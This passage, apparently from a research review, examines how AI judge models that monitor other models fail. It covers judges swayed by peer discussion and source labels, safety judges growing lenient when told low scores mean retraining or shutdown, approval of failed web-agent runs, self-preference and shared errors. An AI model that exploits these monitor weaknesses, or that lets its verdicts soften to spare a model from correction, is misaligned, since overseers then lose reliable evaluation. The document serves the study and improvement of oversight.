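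On TruthfulQA, the discussion changed the ratings of three of the four open-weight judges, but in opposite directions, so the four judges' coefficients average 0.02. A developer who looked only at this average could conclude that the discussion had no effect. The choice of judge could also change the outcome of a comparison between systems. If correct information circulated in one team of agents and errors in another, Mistral's ratings would exaggerate the difference between the teams' answers and Gemma's would understate it.

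A positive γ does not by itself show conformity, because the coefficient reflects only whether the peers were right, not whether the answer agreed with them. Suppose all six peers say swallowed gum stays in the body for good. One agent adopts the claim and another keeps to the correct answer. Both answers have a d of −1. If Mistral lowers its rating for both, the change is justified for the first answer but unfair to the second.

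The model also has no term for a general shift in ratings. A judge that added half a point to every answer whenever it saw a discussion would fit the pattern of agreement bias, but its γ would be near zero. The results show that a discussion can change a judge's ratings of identical answers, and that nobody can assume the direction of the change. They don't show that hiding the discussion would reduce false approvals.

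Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could rate an answer blind, then read the discussion and report whether its rating has changed. That would suit both sides of the dispute over blinding, since the developer would get an independent verdict and still learn what the discussion adds.

### Labels and stated consequences

The suggestion works only if the developer records the first verdict before the judge sees anything else. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open-weight judges compare two summaries of a document, then corrected the labels identifying the kind of system that had written each one. With ordinary prompts, the judges changed 75–85% of their verdicts. The study had no condition in which the judges simply answered again, so part of this change may come from the invitation to reconsider.

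In most of these tests, the same model wrote both summaries, which were paraphrases of each other. Two people who checked 100 pairs called more than 90 ties. Without labels, judges that gave a direct verdict chose the first summary 46–55% of the time. When labels attributed the first summary to a language model and the second to an older extraction program, they chose the first 75–100% of the time. If the judges were following the labels, swapping them should have reversed that preference, but the judges still chose the first summary 75–100% of the time. According to another table in the paper, the swapped labels moved 21–25% of choices towards the second summary, which contradicts those counts. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but the direction of the effect is uncertain.

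Tapwal and colleagues also had judges write notes with quotations and lock them before scoring. Corrected labels then changed only 5–22% of the verdicts. However, judges using this procedure called 82–94% of the unlabelled pairs ties, which left few preferences to overturn. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) tested a stricter version, in which judges made the final decision from the saved record and couldn't consult the original answers. It reports that locking the evidence made judging worse.

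Instructions that mention the consequences of a verdict can also bias a judge. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three open-weight models label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In some conditions, the researchers told the judges that low scores would get the evaluated model retrained or shut down, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users. On the two safety benchmarks, the judges' rates of "unsafe" verdicts fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average. The largest fall on those benchmarks, from 33.1% to 23.3%, was for subtly harmful responses when the prompt mentioned release. The researchers had expected the judges to be more cautious in that condition.

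Judges became more lenient in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, response type and consequence, became stricter in 16, and did not change in 10. The leniency could again reflect a shift in threshold. On one benchmark, the threat of retraining raised Qwen2.5 72B's approval of subtly harmful responses from 61.3% to 67.3% and of good ones from 90.0% to 92.7%. Those rates give a d' of about 1.0 both times, while c moves from −0.78 to −0.95.

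Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of one judge's reasoning traces for references to the consequences and found none. If the search worked, reading the reasoning would not have revealed the bias. But the search may have failed, because its terms included everyday words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful content.

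A judge's own prompt can contain source labels or stated consequences even if the producer supplies neither, so a developer who sets up a cold read also needs to remove them from that prompt.

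## Agreement with web agents whose words the judge never sees

In a cold read, the judge sees only the task and the work, without explanations, verdicts or discussion. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested judges under nearly these conditions in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. The judges saw screenshots and lists of actions but not the web agents' reasoning, and they still approved between 29% and 74% of the failed runs on the main benchmark. This is the most direct evidence that a cold read does not fully remedy agreement bias.

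### What the judges saw

The runs came from two benchmarks. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on a simulated shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum, and OSWorld has 369 tasks in desktop applications. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 47% of the web tasks. UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised for operating graphical interfaces, completed 22% of the desktop tasks.

Scripts with access to the hidden state of each site or computer determined which runs had succeeded. Andrade and colleagues corrected faults in the web scripts, then compared them with human labels from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs. The scripts agreed with the labels 98% of the time and never passed a run that people had failed. The labels may be lenient, though. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 high-quality runs that AgentRewardBench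 counts as successes and judged 8 of them failures. If the scripts are equally lenient, the judges approved more failed runs than the figures below suggest.

Each judge read the task, then the run as alternating screenshots and actions, such as a click on a numbered button. It answered "success", "partial success" or "failure", and only "success" counted as approval.

The read was not perfectly cold, because the action that ends a web run contains the agent's answer. In one run, the agent used it to say that the least expensive red blanket was in the cart. The desktop agent could also give a reason for believing that it had finished. The actions appeared in assistant turns, where Khullar and colleagues found judges to be more lenient towards their own work. But that position can't be the main cause of the judge's approval of failed runs. Andrade and colleagues also tried an older prompt by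 Pan and colleagues, which lists the actions in the user's message, and the judge still approved 47% of failed web runs, compared with 53% under the main prompt. The older prompt also adds grading instructions and shows only the last screenshot, so the six-point difference may have nothing to do with position.

### Approval of failed runs

Andrade and colleagues tested 14 judges from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta. The table gives false and true approval rates for six of them.

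| Judge | Web: false (%) | Web: true (%) | Desktop: false (%) | Desktop: true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69 | 94 | 51 | 99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58 | 85 | 54 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 90 | 37 | 97 |
| Qwen3 235B | 53 | 86 | 44 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 88 | 24 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 83 | 14 | 90 |

The researchers also calculated bias and distance skewness. Bias is the share of all runs that the judge wrongly approved minus the share it wrongly rejected. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias on the web tasks was 26 percentage points. Distance skewness measures how lopsided the errors are, and is zero when wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections are equally common. Both measures depend on how often the agent fails, so the approval rates are easier to compare across agents. On the web tasks, those rates give an average criterion (c) of about −0.60, which means the judges were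 lenient, and an average d' of about 1.1, which means they were not very good at telling successes from failures.

Rewording the question didn't remove the leniency. Verdicts stayed near the top of every scale across 28 scoring templates, which included reordered criteria, new labels and numerical scales. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated its confidence that a web run was correct, 74% of its ratings fell in the top tenth of the scale, although fewer than half of the runs had succeeded. Removing the middle option, "partial success", raised the false approval rate from 53% to 64%, while the true approval rate stayed at 90%.

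Majority voting over eight verdicts barely helped, because a single verdict on a failed web run was wrong about half the time. *Beyond Consensus* likewise reports that standard voting could not correct judges' failure to reject invalid outputs. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason at length lowered its false approval rate to 45%.

### Judges and agents from different model families

If judges mainly favoured work by related models, they should judge an agent from another company more strictly. Andrade and colleagues varied the judge and the agent on the web tasks.

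| Judge | Agent's model | Tasks the agent completed (%) | False approval rate (%) | True approval rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 53 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33 | 37 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 72 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 31 | 58 | 85 |

The agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o offer the best comparison because they were about equally capable. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 37% of each agent's failed runs, so sharing a model family with the agent made no visible difference. This result doesn't show whether model families make the same mistakes. Both judges approved more failures by the strongest agent, probably because a capable agent's failures look more like successes.

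The results by run length support the same conclusion. On the desktop tasks, three judges approved an average of 59% of failed runs with at most ten steps but only 11% of those with more than 30. In the longer runs, the agent's mistakes were often easy to see, such as repeatedly opening irrelevant applications.

### Approving an answer without evidence

One web task asked for the most specific location given for an item whose picture included a Black Friday logo. The agent's only action was to answer "Shaw (Washington, D.C.)". It had not opened the listing, and nothing on the screen gave a location. The judge reasoned that clicking on the item would lead to a page with the location. It then approved the run and praised the agent for extracting the location from that page.

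The answer matched the benchmark's key, so the run counted as a success and this approval is not among the false approvals above. But the judge had no grounds for it. Under the stricter rule in *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer is still a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify it through its environment, so the judge was wrong by that standard. A judge's measured leniency therefore depends partly on whether the benchmark grades only the result or also how the agent reached it.

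### Self-grounded verification

Andrade and colleagues' remedy is to make the judge commit to a standard before it sees the run. They call it self-grounded verification. In one of their examples, the task was to buy the cheapest deodorant in a certain category with the word "killer" on the packaging. The agent searched for "deodorant killer", put the first result in the cart and stopped. An ordinary judge approved. The two-step version works like this:

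1. The judge model receives only the task and the first screenshot, and describes how people usually accomplish such a task. For the deodorant, it listed opening the category, searching, sorting by price, checking the packaging and completing the checkout.
2. In a separate request, the model receives the full run together with this description and a caution that parts of it may be irrelevant. It reasons about the run and gives a verdict. This time it chose "partial success", because the agent had not compared prices or checked the packaging.

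The model draws its standard k from P(k | task, first screenshot) and its verdict from P(verdict | task, full run, k). It sets k before seeing the full run, so the run cannot influence k. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web tasks to test how much this separation matters. The d' column follows from their approval rates.

| Procedure | False approval rate (%) | True approval rate (%) | d' |
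|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verdict | 53 | 90 | 1.21 |
| Standard and verdict in one reply, run in view | 51 | 90 | 1.26 |
| Two requests, same prompts | 33 | 85 | 1.48 |
| Two requests, special prompt for the standard | 29 | 84 | 1.55 |

Writing a standard had almost no effect when the model could already see the run, because it tended to write a standard that suited the run. This may also explain why telling judges to determine their own answer first had so little effect in Cai and colleagues' experiment, where the judges could see the proposed answer throughout.

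The quality of the standard mattered less than its timing. The false approval rate was 31% when a weaker model wrote the standard and 32% when the researchers added random noise to it. Giving an ordinary judge a web search tool left its false approval rate at 56%. Combining standards from three model families lowered the false approval rate to 24%, with a true approval rate of 82%.

Self-grounded verification made the judges stricter and more discerning. On the web tasks, d' rose for all 14 judges, from about 1.1 to 1.4 on average, while c moved from about −0.60 to −0.28. In a test with numerical ratings, the two-step method also raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74, while statistically recalibrating the ordinary judge's ratings left it at 0.65. Some of the extra rejections are defensible. In one task, an agent told to buy the least expensive canvas print with grapes bought the first search result.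 The script passed the run, but the two-step judge failed it because nothing in it showed that the print was the cheapest.

The gains carried over to live supervision, in which the judge sends its criticism back to the agent. The web agent completed 45% of its tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step judge, at 2.2 times the original token use. For the desktop agent, the figures were 22%, 24% and 27%. A simulated robot that had to hang up a tool succeeded in 24% of its attempts when working alone, 16% with an ordinary judge and 32% with the two-step judge, but with only 50 attempts per condition, these differences could be due to chance.

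Even with the two-step method, GPT-5 approved 19% of failed web runs and Llama 4 Maverick approved 44%. Andrade and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to vision. In one case, the agent and the judge both miscounted the objects in a picture. In another, the judge missed that the agent had posted a comment in the wrong place.

Self-grounded verification hides the work from the judge until the judge has written its standard, much as Dhuliawala and colleagues' factored checking hides the draft. A cold read shows the judge the work from the start. Once the standard is written, the judge could see anything, including the producer's reasoning, so a developer can combine the method with either a cold or an informed read. The method's success suggests that finished work can anchor a judge even without an accompanying argument. A cold read does not prevent this, because a judge has to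 see the work to assess it.

### Agreement with the agent or general leniency

Andrade and colleagues never showed their judges the agents' reasoning, so their results show how lenient the judges were without it, but not how much hiding it reduced their leniency. Sun and colleagues come closer to answering that question. They had 27 judges assess 1,019 human-labeled computer-use runs. The judges saw the last five screenshots and all of the agent's reasoning and actions, and they wrongly approved runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected them.

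The researchers then removed parts of this input for twelve judges. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points on average without the agent's reasoning, and by 7.2 without any of the agent's text, including its actions. Changing which screenshots the judges saw changed accuracy by less than half a point. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's narrative and are therefore easily fooled by a confident claim of success. The evidence that they are easily fooled is thin, because hiding the reasoning should have raised accuracy if such claims caused most of the errors. But the paper reports only accuracy for this test, so the false approval rate may have fallen while other errors increased.

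*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) provides a better test of agreement with the agent by using recordings of people instead. People recorded themselves completing pairs of computer tasks with slightly different instructions. Swapping the instructions within each pair made each competent recording a failure at its new instruction. In one, the instruction called for a triangle in a logo and the person drew a pentagon. The recordings contain no AI reasoning or claims of success. The table shows how five judges did on the 528 tasks that were hardest for three other models.

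| Judge | Mismatched recordings not rejected (%) | Matching recordings approved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B, full recording at once | 56.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, full recording at once | 52.8 | 85.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 24.6 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 10.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 10.0 | 71.8 |

Lù and colleagues counted unusable replies as errors, so the first column slightly overstates false approvals for any judge that gave such replies. Even so, two of these judges approved more than half of the mismatched recordings. Agreement with an AI producer's account cannot explain these approvals, though a sequence of sensible-looking actions may still have swayed the judges.

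The same table shows that not all judges lean towards approval, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made more mistakes by rejecting good work than by approving bad work. In Sun and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.2 rejected about 119 successful runs and accepted about 45 failed ones, which contradicts their claim that every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task. Brown and colleagues' judges were also easier to sway towards rejection than towards approval on most datasets. Leniency varies from judge to judge, and the best of the newer ones show little of it on ordinary runs. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly approved 11% of Sun and colleagues' failed runs and wrongly rejected 9% of the successful ones. Both rates rose to 30% on a subset made up mostly of runs that the human annotators had disagreed on.

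### What a screenshot leaves out

Some false approvals happen because the judge lacks the evidence to tell failure from success. If a successful run and a failed run can end with the same screenshot, a judge that sees only that screenshot and approves it will sometimes be wrong. *Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument, in which a judge can eliminate such errors only by inspecting the underlying state or by approving nothing.

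Missing evidence may explain why Sun and colleagues found the opposite effect of run length from Andrade and colleagues. On OSWorld, Sun and colleagues' judges had a false approval rate that rose from 20% to 37% on runs longer than 16 steps. Those judges saw only the last five screenshots, which often aren't enough to confirm what happened earlier, whereas Andrade and colleagues' judges saw the whole run. The agents also differed, so the missing evidence may not be the cause.

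Direct inspection catches errors that judges miss. In *OpenComputer* (2026), scripts that read the state of the applications matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 runs, compared with 95 for a judge model that worked from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Two ordinary judges approved the run, but a judge that could inspect the machine found the extra clips. Poor evidence can also lead judges to reject successful runs. In another case, the ordinary judges failed a run because only the app's database showed that the playlist was in the right order.

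Poor evidence and weak vision also cannot explain all of the leniency, because self-grounded verification reduced the judges' false approvals and raised d' without giving them any new information about the run. In the deodorant example, the ordinary judge could see that the agent had never sorted by price.

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, went furthest in removing the agent's influence. They point out that removing an agent's narration still leaves a record of actions the agent chose, so one of their judges saw no record and inspected only the files and accounts the agent left behind. The judges were detecting harm, not checking whether the agent had completed its task. This judge caught 78% of 127 harmful runs, compared with 60% for a judge that read the record and the agent's final message. It also raised more false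 alarms, flagging 14 of 86 harmless desktop runs compared with 6. Only the judge that read the record caught another ten harms, usually because the agent had obeyed a harmful instruction without changing anything. Flagging a run when either judge detected harm caught 86% of the harmful runs.

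## Preference for familiar text and shared errors

A judge that sees only the finished files is still influenced by its training. A fresh session of the producer's own model avoids self-attribution bias, but it has the same weights. It may favor the text because it resembles what it would write, and it may accept a mistake because it would have made the same one. Researchers studied the preference for familiar text first, but recent evidence suggests that shared errors do more damage.

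### Recognising its own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* whether models prefer their own writing because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human-written summaries. Each model then compared its own summaries with those from other sources, without being told who wrote them. In one test it had to choose the better summary, and in another the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could identify its own only when the alternative was written by a person.

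All three models favoured their own summaries. To test whether recognition was behind this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognised their own writing. After training on pairs from 500 articles, both identified it correctly more than 90% of the time, and their preference for their own summaries also grew. Across the fine-tuned versions, this preference increased roughly linearly with recognition ability. Training on one news collection had the same effect when the models were tested on the other. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels, followed the same linear relationship.

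Panickssery and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had made the models write better summaries, which would have justified the models' preference for their own work. Judges compared summaries from before and after the training and slightly favoured the older ones. But the researchers acknowledge that the linear correlation between self-recognition and self-preference doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A greater sensitivity to familiar wording could produce both.

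### Low perplexity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that familiar wording is the real cause. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens:

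perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p(token, given everything before it))

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by picking tokens to which it assigned high probability.

The researchers used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses to the same message. Six open-weight models judged the same pairs. Most of them favoured the response with the lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For four of the six judges, a response with a given advantage in perplexity won about equally often whether or not the pair included the judge's own response.

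GPT-4 showed the largest self-preference in the study. When people preferred its response to a rival's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the rival's, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This gap of 0.52 probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs, so the remaining 12% are likely to include many close calls, on which an unbiased judge would also do worse. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so their explanation remains untested on that model.

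The two studies' findings may also apply to different kinds of models. Perplexity explained the preference in judges that were small and old, much like the Llama 2 model that could barely recognise its own summaries. GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and might have used that ability when judging.

### What hiding the author would change

If a judge model prefers its own text because it recognises it, the preference should depend on which author the judge identifies. A false label should then redirect the preference, and disguising the style should remove it. If the judge prefers its own text because of low perplexity, a label should have no effect, because the words stay the same, and another model's text should get the same advantage whenever it is equally predictable. Under either explanation, leaving the author's name out of the prompt isn't enough to remove the preference, because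 the judge can still respond to the wording.

When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on the XSUM summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary falsely labelled as their own. The swap had no clear effect on the CNN/DailyMail results, or on Llama 2 with either collection. The XSUM result and the label effects that Chae and colleagues found show that a label can create a preference, but not that recognition explains the preference when there is no label.

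A better test is whether judges favour text that resembles their own but that another model wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models judged these "students" against each other. Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards a student that learned from the judge or from a related model.

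If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The preference leakage score is the average of this excess for the two judges, each measured on its own student.

| Teachers, who also judge | Score with Mistral students (%) | Score with Qwen students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6 | 27.9 |
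| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1 | 1.7 |

The large scores, which all involve Gemini, favour the familiarity explanation, since the students' answers were not the judges' own. GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that each is as biased toward the other's student as toward its own. The score would then not detect a bias that both judges have.

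The bias grew with the share of the training data that came from the teacher model. Li and colleagues count two models as related if they are the same model, if one descends from the other or was trained on its outputs, or if they belong to the same family. Developers seldom disclose which models' outputs they trained on, so a team that picks a judge from a different company may still get one trained on the producer's outputs, or on those of the same teacher model.

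### Preferring an answer because it is better

A model that usually writes better answers than its rivals should usually prefer its own. To measure bias, researchers need to separate this justified preference from any unjustified preference, and the size of the bias they find depends heavily on how they do this.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Where exactly one of the two answers was correct, a judge's preference for its own answer counted as legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it was wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own maths answer, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of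 the time on the factual questions.

These figures are compatible because the model was rarely the one that was wrong. A judge that always chose its own answer would also have a high share of legitimate preferences if its answers were usually better. The 86% is therefore more informative about the judge, and it is close in meaning to a false approval rate. On the maths and factual questions, the more accurate models had higher rates of harmful preference, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

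Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the majority view of a panel of three other models in *Beyond the Surface*. They defined bias as the win rate a judge gives its own responses minus the win rate the panel gives them. The bias was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B.

The larger figure may not reflect any preference. A judge that picks at random gives its own responses a win rate of 50%. If the panel gave a very weak model's responses a win rate of 8%, that model would show a bias of 42 points just by picking at random.

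The same researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' responses in one style, such as a humorous one. With the "attractive" style, the bias of the base Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the 70B version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. This helps developers who want a fairer judge, but it doesn't show why the bias exists, because rewriting disguises the author and also changes the text's perplexity.

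### Swapping in someone else's wrong answer

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. If so, it should vote just as readily for another model's wrong answer to the same question. They repeated four earlier studies with this control. Where the judge's own answer had lost to a reference answer, they replaced it with another model's losing answer and measured how much the judge's preference changed.

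| Judge and task | Preference for its own inferior answer (%) | Excess over another model's inferior answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4 | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 32.9 | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 42.4 | +3.1 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2 | −22.8 |

The first column shows the average probability that the judge assigned to its own answer. Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On the news summaries used in the research that began this subject, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for an inferior summary if they had written it themselves than if another model had.

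The 10.4% is an average, and some capable judges kept a substantial bias. The result for Qwen2.5-72B on maths comes from only 20 wrong answers, but the same model had an excess of 19.3 points on 50 factual questions. The replacement answer could also be wrong in a different way from the judge's, which might make it easier to reject. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge and got similar but less precise results.

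Chen, Wei and colleagues had reported that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before the verdict. Later results with a new control cast doubt on this remedy. Reasoning step by step helped some judges but seemed to increase the bias of the Qwen models.

### Judges that mark themselves down

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of equal quality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' responses to 100 everyday requests, and the researchers paired responses whose average scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. Each model judged pairs that included its own response, seeing each pair in both orders, and a vote counted only if the model chose the same response both times. The baseline was how often the model chose a given response when both came from other models.

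| Judge | Chose its own response (%) | Baseline (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1 | 43.4 | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6 | 34.1 | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5 | 37.1 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 42.2 | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three showed no significant bias. Llama 3.2 3B is in the last group only because it almost never chose the same response when the order was swapped, so its score of nearly zero doesn't show that it judged fairly.

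The method relies on two models, GPT-5 and Gemini, to decide which responses are equally good. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, people's groupings matched the models' 79.8% of the time. If the two models overrated Claude's responses, Claude's accurate ratings of its own work would look too harsh. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model will overrate its own work in a fresh session, because some models may underrate it.

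Yang and colleagues also had judges choose the better response separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then picked the response that won on most of these criteria. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among the models where it had been large.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

If most apparent self-preference comes from judges that can't tell when an answer is wrong, a judge's knowledge should matter more than whose work it reads. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025), using business and finance questions written by professionals, plus some maths and reasoning questions. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models. Five of these models also served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer itself.

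The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts about which of two answers was correct. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Reference answer shown to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

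Questions that a judge gets wrong may also be harder to mark, but difficulty can't be the main reason agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.30, since giving the judge an expert's answer raised it to 0.83. Giving the judge its own answer made agreement worse. This is another reason to doubt the instruction that Cai and colleagues tried, to determine one's own answer first, because a judge with a false belief will measure the work against that belief. Phi-4, a smaller model, agreed with the experts no better than chance (−0.08) on the questions it couldn't answer.

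When the producer makes a mistake because it lacks some information, a fresh session of the same model will usually lack it too, which places it in the right-hand column. In a cold read without a reference answer, the judge is therefore weakest on the answers that are most important to reject.

The judges also passed wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, and giving them an expert's answer as a reference narrowed that gap. References written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct by experts worked nearly as well as the experts' own, with an average kappa across the judges of 0.61 compared with 0.69. Unchecked references are risky, because deliberately wrong ones lowered the average kappa to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for no reference.

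### What a shared error costs

Suppose the online shop's producer answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about tax, such as whether a delivery charge is taxable, and gets 200 wrong. The judge works out its own answer to each question and approves the producer's answer if the two match. The judge also gets 200 wrong. The number of the producer's errors it misses depends on how many of these 200 questions the producer also got wrong.

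| Producer's errors that the judge also makes | False approval rate (%) | True approval rate (%) | d' | c | Right verdicts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 (independent errors) | 20 | 80 | 1.68 | 0 | 800 |
| 100 of 200 | 50 | 87.5 | 1.15 | −0.58 | 800 |
| 150 of 200 | 75 | 93.8 | 0.86 | −1.10 | 800 |
| 200 of 200 | 100 | 100 | – | – | 800 |

If the errors are independent, the judge is wrong on 20% of the questions the producer got wrong, the same rate as on the others, so it misses 40 errors. If it makes half of the producer's errors, it misses 100. In the last row, it approves every answer. Its verdicts are right 80% of the time in every row, because for each additional error it misses, it wrongly rejects one fewer correct answer. A developer who checked only the judge's accuracy would therefore not notice the problem.

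The criterion, c, also moves towards leniency, although this judge only compares answers and has no bias towards approval. This shift would look like agreement bias to an experimenter. Some of the leniency that researchers have measured in cold judges could therefore be shared error, which neither a stricter prompt nor a fresh session can correct.

If producer and judge have the same error rate, e, the share of errors that the judge misses is

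e + φ(1 − e)

where φ (phi) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. With an error rate of 20%, a φ of 0.375 is enough for the judge to miss half of the errors.

A fresh session of the producer probably catches slips much better than misconceptions. It will probably not repeat a chance error such as a dropped minus sign, but a false rule about delivery charges is stored in the weights, which both sessions share. Tsui's small models, which rarely corrected their own real errors, would be near the bottom of the table.

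### How similar different models' mistakes are

Choosing another model as the judge should reduce the overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much remains, using two public sets of multiple-choice results. They counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard with more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

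On questions with several wrong options, a judge that answers incorrectly can still catch the producer's error if it picks a different wrong option. If the judge also errs on half of the questions the producer gets wrong, and picks the same option as the producer in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the producer's errors. With independent errors and four options, it would miss about 7%.

After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often on Helm and 6.6 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models agreed on more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys might contribute to this. If a key marks the correct answer as wrong, accurate models will all appear to make the same mistake.

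Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company as a judge that marked other models' answers against its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is different.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also score models higher if those models make similar mistakes. Two accurate models agree often for the innocent reason that both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers' measure of similarity removes this expected agreement:

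similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

They calculate both terms from the probabilities that the models give to each option, so different wrong answers count as disagreement.

Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

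These correlations do not show that similarity causes the higher marks. But a judge that approves answers it would also have given would produce this pattern even if it had no preference for the author's style.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that errors became more alike as models improved. Another model of similar ability may therefore be less useful for catching a model's mistakes as they become harder for people to spot.

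### Nine judges and about two votes

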